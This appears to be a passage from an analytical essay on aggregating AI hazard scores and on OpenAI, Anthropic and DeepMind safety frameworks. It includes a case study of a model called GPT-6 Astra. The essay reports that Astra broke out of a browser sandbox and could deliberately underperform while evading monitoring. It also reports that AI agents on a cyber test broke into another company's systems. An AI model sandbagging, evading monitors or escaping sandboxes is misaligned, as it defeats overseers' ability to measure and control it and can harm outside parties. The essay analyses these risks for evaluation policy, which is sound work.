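Under a power mean, the uneven system scores higher than the even one once the exponent p is above about 1.3. The exponent must be far higher when the uneven system's best score is only slightly above the even system's scores. For example, (75, 10, 10, 10) ranks as more dangerous than (69, 69, 69, 69) only when p is above about 17, which is close to using the maximum.

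Developers generally assume that expected harm doesn't rise in proportion to each score. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for example, a model counts as low risk if it is about as useful to a weapon builder as textbooks and search engines. The mean would be a sensible measure if expected harm did rise in proportion, so that going from 0 to 10 added as much of it as going from 80 to 90.

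Random errors raise the maximum score, just as they lower the minimum. If a model's true level is 60 on each of ten hazards and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3, its highest score averages about 64.6. If the danger level is 65, the model has a 39% chance of causing at least one false alarm. A false alarm wastes the developer's time and money, but it is usually less serious than a missed danger.

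A measure of general ability can lead to the opposite mistake if someone uses it as a warning sign. The uneven system's geometric mean is only 17.3, so a rule that penalises imbalance would fairly rate it as far from general, but the system is already dangerous. Fourati's coherence-based measure of general intelligence has the same limitation. Doubling one of ten abilities raises their geometric mean by only 7%, even if the doubled ability has become a serious threat. For GPT-5, that would raise the geometric mean from 16 to about 17.

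### When an attack needs several capabilities

Using a system's highest score as its overall score is suitable when an attacker needs only one of the dangerous capabilities and can choose whichever works. Some attacks need several capabilities at once. If an attack has three independent steps, and a system's scores are its chances of completing each one, its chance of completing the attack is the product of the three scores.

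| Attacker | No AI | System with 90, 10, 10 | System with 69, 69, 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who relies on the AI for every step | 0% | 0.9% | 33% |
| Expert who is weak only at the first step | 8% | 73% | 56% |

The expert in the table completes the first step 10% of the time and each of the other two 90% of the time, and uses the AI only for the first step. The first system is therefore more useful to the expert. The second system is much more useful to the novice, yet it passes every test when the threshold is 70 on each capability.

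The right rule for a hazard therefore depends on the attacker. The threat from novices is best scored with something like a product or a minimum over the steps of an attack, and the threat from experts with something closer to a maximum. Developers distinguish between the two groups. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one biological threshold for helping novices create known threats and a higher one for helping experts develop new and highly dangerous ones.

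### The developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI's 2023 framework covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the model's overall score was its highest rating in any category.

OpenAI planned to rate each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if its ratings after safeguards were all medium or below, and continue developing it only if they were all high or below. A model rated medium in all four fields could therefore be released, but one rated high in one field and low in the other three could not. OpenAI explained that it would act when any one capability rose, because capabilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate.

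When one category is already high, a single overall level doesn't show whether a second has also risen to high. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this problem by attaching safeguards to each category separately. It tracks three categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), each with two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through other policies.

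The safeguards differ by category. A model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against theft and misuse before release. One that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. The framework requires only security controls for a model that reaches High in self-improvement. For a Critical model in any category, OpenAI said that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

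The 2025 framework also covers some combinations of capabilities. OpenAI notes that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring the company relies on to control every other risk. If a model with long-range autonomy is also High or Critical in any category, OpenAI proposes requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. One capability thus changes how much another matters, much as a Choquet integral gives pairs of criteria their own weights.

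Anthropic originally used a similar system. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, explains that the first version of the company's policy tied each capability level to a set of safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The company changed its approach in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has separate thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research. It now distinguishes what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

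One of Anthropic's thresholds combines three criteria. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. None of these needs to be alarming on its own. A combined threshold can catch moderate capabilities that separate limits on each criterion would miss, but only if someone has thought of the combination in advance.

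Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports that assess a model's overall risk and whether its benefits justify that risk. This makes the final decision partly compensatory, because a large enough benefit can make up for a risk. That may be reasonable if the developer estimates both correctly, but the developer profits from approving the model. Anthropic aims to have independent experts review the reports, which would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

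Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works more like OpenAI's. It sets "critical capability levels" for separate fields, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close to one.

### Averaged safety grades

Published safety grades are more likely than these frameworks to average scores. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to harmful requests in 12 hazard categories. It grades them from Poor to Excellent, mainly by how often they give unacceptable answers compared with a reference system.

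Pooling the answers from all the categories works like taking a mean. If the 12 categories are equally large, a chatbot that answers unacceptably 12% of the time in one category and never in the others has an overall rate of 1%, the same as a chatbot with a rate of 1% in every category. Grades for individual hazards can distinguish the two. AILuminate also measures something different from the frameworks, because a chatbot that reliably refuses to help build a bomb gets a good grade even if it knows how.

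The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies instead of models. A panel of experts grades each company in several areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the overall grade is an average. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, although no company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers preparations for controlling far more capable AI. Anthropic's better grades in other areas raised its average. The overall grade is useful for comparing companies' general conduct, but a reader who cares most about existential safety needs the grade for that area.

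| Scheme | What it rates | How it combines categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A model's risk after safeguards | Highest level in any category |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model's capabilities | Separate thresholds with separate safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A model's capabilities and how people use it | Separate thresholds, then an overall judgement of risks and benefits |
| Google DeepMind | A model's capabilities | Separate thresholds |
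| AILuminate | A chatbot's answers | Rate of unacceptable answers |
| AI Safety Index | A company's practices | Average of grades |

### GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities

A single model's ratings can differ widely across categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in any category. The company had released its first model with a High cybersecurity rating only seven months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

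If below High counts as 0, High as 1 and Critical as 2, Astra's mean is 1. A model rated High in all three categories would have the same mean but would not need any of the safeguards for Critical models.

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses the biology tests below to judge whether a model is close to Critical.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Indicative level for Critical |
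|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: breaking through software defences | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | – |
| Cyber: reverse engineering, four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | – |
| Cyber: attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | – |
| Biology: how well virus shells package | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Biology: effects of changes to a protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Biology: which viruses enter which cells | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

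Astra's cyber results rose sharply, while two of the three biology results hardly changed. This contrast is too large and consistent to be only a matter of scale. Still, the rows use different units, so gains can't be compared directly across them, and scores near the middle of a test's range tend to change fastest.

OpenAI based the Critical rating on more than benchmark scores. A model meets the cyber threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions, so the rule takes the maximum within the category. One condition is the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours, without guidance from the experts supervising it, and needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12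 hours.

Irregular, the outside security company that ran the 226-challenge test in the table, got less clear-cut results. Some of Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical rating therefore involved judgement about what counts as "hardened" and "many", but both sets of results show a clear increase over Sol.

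Astra's cyber ability stood out from its other dangerous capabilities, but it was also part of a broad rise in what the model could do on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of computer use, up from Sol's 65.7%. It also claims the best results of any model in software engineering and science. Biological design is the main exception, so a broad rise isn't a complete explanation either.

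OpenAI's next flagship narrowed the gap in one category. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its ratings as Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and self-improvement. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump.

Under the maximum, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same rating, although the newer model has reached High in one more category. A mirror image of leximin would separate them by comparing their highest levels first, then their second-highest, and so on. The maximum can also affect what people focus on. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical in biology, but wrote that he would have worried more about the possibility if the model had not already been Critical in cybersecurity.

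### What thresholds encourage developers to do

Crossing a threshold makes a model slower and more expensive to develop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. The company estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures were partly a response to a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But Astra's approach to a single threshold added to the cost of developing the whole model, including parts unrelated to cybersecurity.

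Developers therefore have a reason to keep a model just below each threshold, or at least to get a test score that puts it there. Unlike on a capability benchmark, a developer gains from a low score on a hazard test, and it can get one in many ways, such as by giving the model too little time or the wrong tools.

The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. One of OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology covers practical laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.3% because it often refused to answer. When OpenAI counted each refusal as correct, the score was 90%. OpenAI uses the adjusted scores as a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

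Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests. On the fourth, its adjusted score was 45%, below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI still treated it as High. A rule that required passing every test would have put the model below High, while a rule that required passing only one would let a single badly designed test decide the result. OpenAI used judgement instead, which is flexible but makes the result harder for outsiders to predict or check.

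A model might also hold back on a test of its own accord. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, where researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught. This does not show that it did so in the hazard tests, but a low hazard score is weaker evidence of safety when a model has this ability.

The developer also writes the thresholds. In OpenAI's 2023 version, one way for a model to be Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit serious flaws in "all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for many well-protected critical systems, which makes the threshold easier to reach. A company trying to avoid the rating would probably not have made that change or given the rating to Astra. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, but still released it on September 3, with stronger safeguards and restricted access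 to its most advanced cyber skills.

The thresholds also give no credit for reducing a hazard that is already below them. If the threshold is 70, a developer that cuts a score from 69 to 20 gets the same result as one that leaves it at 69, and a model that scores 69 on every hazard passes. An overall risk estimate could reward each reduction, but it would require a way to compare cyber risks with biological ones.

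Averaging safety with capability creates a different problem, because high capability can offset low safety. Suppose one model scores 95 for capability and 40 for safety, and another scores 70 and 60. The first has the higher mean, 67.5 to 65. A safety gate at 50 would exclude the first model, but a gate has the same drawback as the hazard thresholds.

The trade-off is especially troubling when the same skill is both an achievement and a danger. OpenAI advertises Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, alongside its results in mathematics and reasoning. The system card includes the same score in its evidence on dangerous capabilities. An index that counted the score only as an achievement would reward developers for making their models more dangerous.

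### Whether averaged benchmarks cause dangerous spikes

Scoring developers on an average may encourage dangerous capabilities, because a developer scored this way works on the skills where extra points take the least effort, and some of those skills, such as coding, are also useful for causing harm. To see how much the rule might matter, suppose that coding is now the easy subject in the earlier example of one developer's choices, so that the same effort earns three times as many points in coding as in mathematics or writing. Suppose also that a coding score of 7 makes the model dangerous.

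| Rule | Coding score with 11 units of effort | Effort at which coding reaches 7 | Other two scores at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 9.9 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 9 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Geometric mean | 5.7 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| Minimum | 2.3 | 103 | 7 |

Under the arithmetic mean, the developer reaches the danger level with about 40% of the effort it would need under the geometric mean. If the developer's budget keeps growing, it reaches that level under every rule, so the rule affects only when the model becomes dangerous and how uneven its capabilities are by then. Under the minimum, the model would be as good at everything else as it is at the dangerous capability.

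The example gives the opposite result if the easy subject is harmless. If writing were the easiest to improve, the developer's coding score with 11 units of effort would be 1 under the arithmetic mean, 1.9 under the geometric mean and 2.3 under the minimum. Averaging would then delay dangerous coding skill, and a rule that penalised imbalance would encourage it. The argument therefore depends on dangerous skills also being easy to improve.

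OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* provides some evidence of that overlap. It reports significant advances by Astra in both coding and cybersecurity in the same set of internal evaluations. Finding a flaw in a program requires much of the same knowledge as fixing one, so the two advances are probably related. By contrast, Astra's general progress in science carried over very little to the biological design tests, which suggests that dangerous skills don't automatically improve with other skills.

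This is still a correlation, and it concerns only the second step. The first step, that averaged benchmarks led OpenAI to concentrate on coding, is harder to support. Businesses pay for coding whatever the benchmarks measure, and a model that codes well can speed up its developer's own research. OpenAI also sells cyber skills directly, because people who defend computer systems want them. Each of these would have given the company a reason to build much the same model even without averaged benchmarks.

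The other evidence on the first step is indirect. The experiment with medical questions showed that a weighted sum of criteria can distort what a model learns, but those criteria were direct training rewards, which have a much stronger effect than a public leaderboard. Raman and colleagues found that developers on LM Arena tended to improve most in the categories where they had been behind. That would tend to even out their profiles, but the ratings measure what users like in a chatbot, not dangerous capabilities.

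A more direct test would be to train copies of the same model on the same tasks, combining the rewards with an arithmetic mean for some copies and a geometric mean for others, and then measure dangerous capabilities that were not part of the training. This could separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of what customers want. Researchers could run the test fairly cheaply with small models, but small models may be too weak at cyberattacks for a difference to show.

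For public benchmarks, a change in an index's weights offers the best chance to test whether averages drive the spikes. If they do, developers that care most about the index should shift towards the skills that gained weight, and the related hazards should rise faster in their models than in others. The test would require hazard scores from the same tests before and after the change, and some record of where each developer spent its effort. Developers rarely publish such records, and they often replace their hazard tests. OpenAI, for example, retired three cyber tests and two biology tests around the time of Astra's release.
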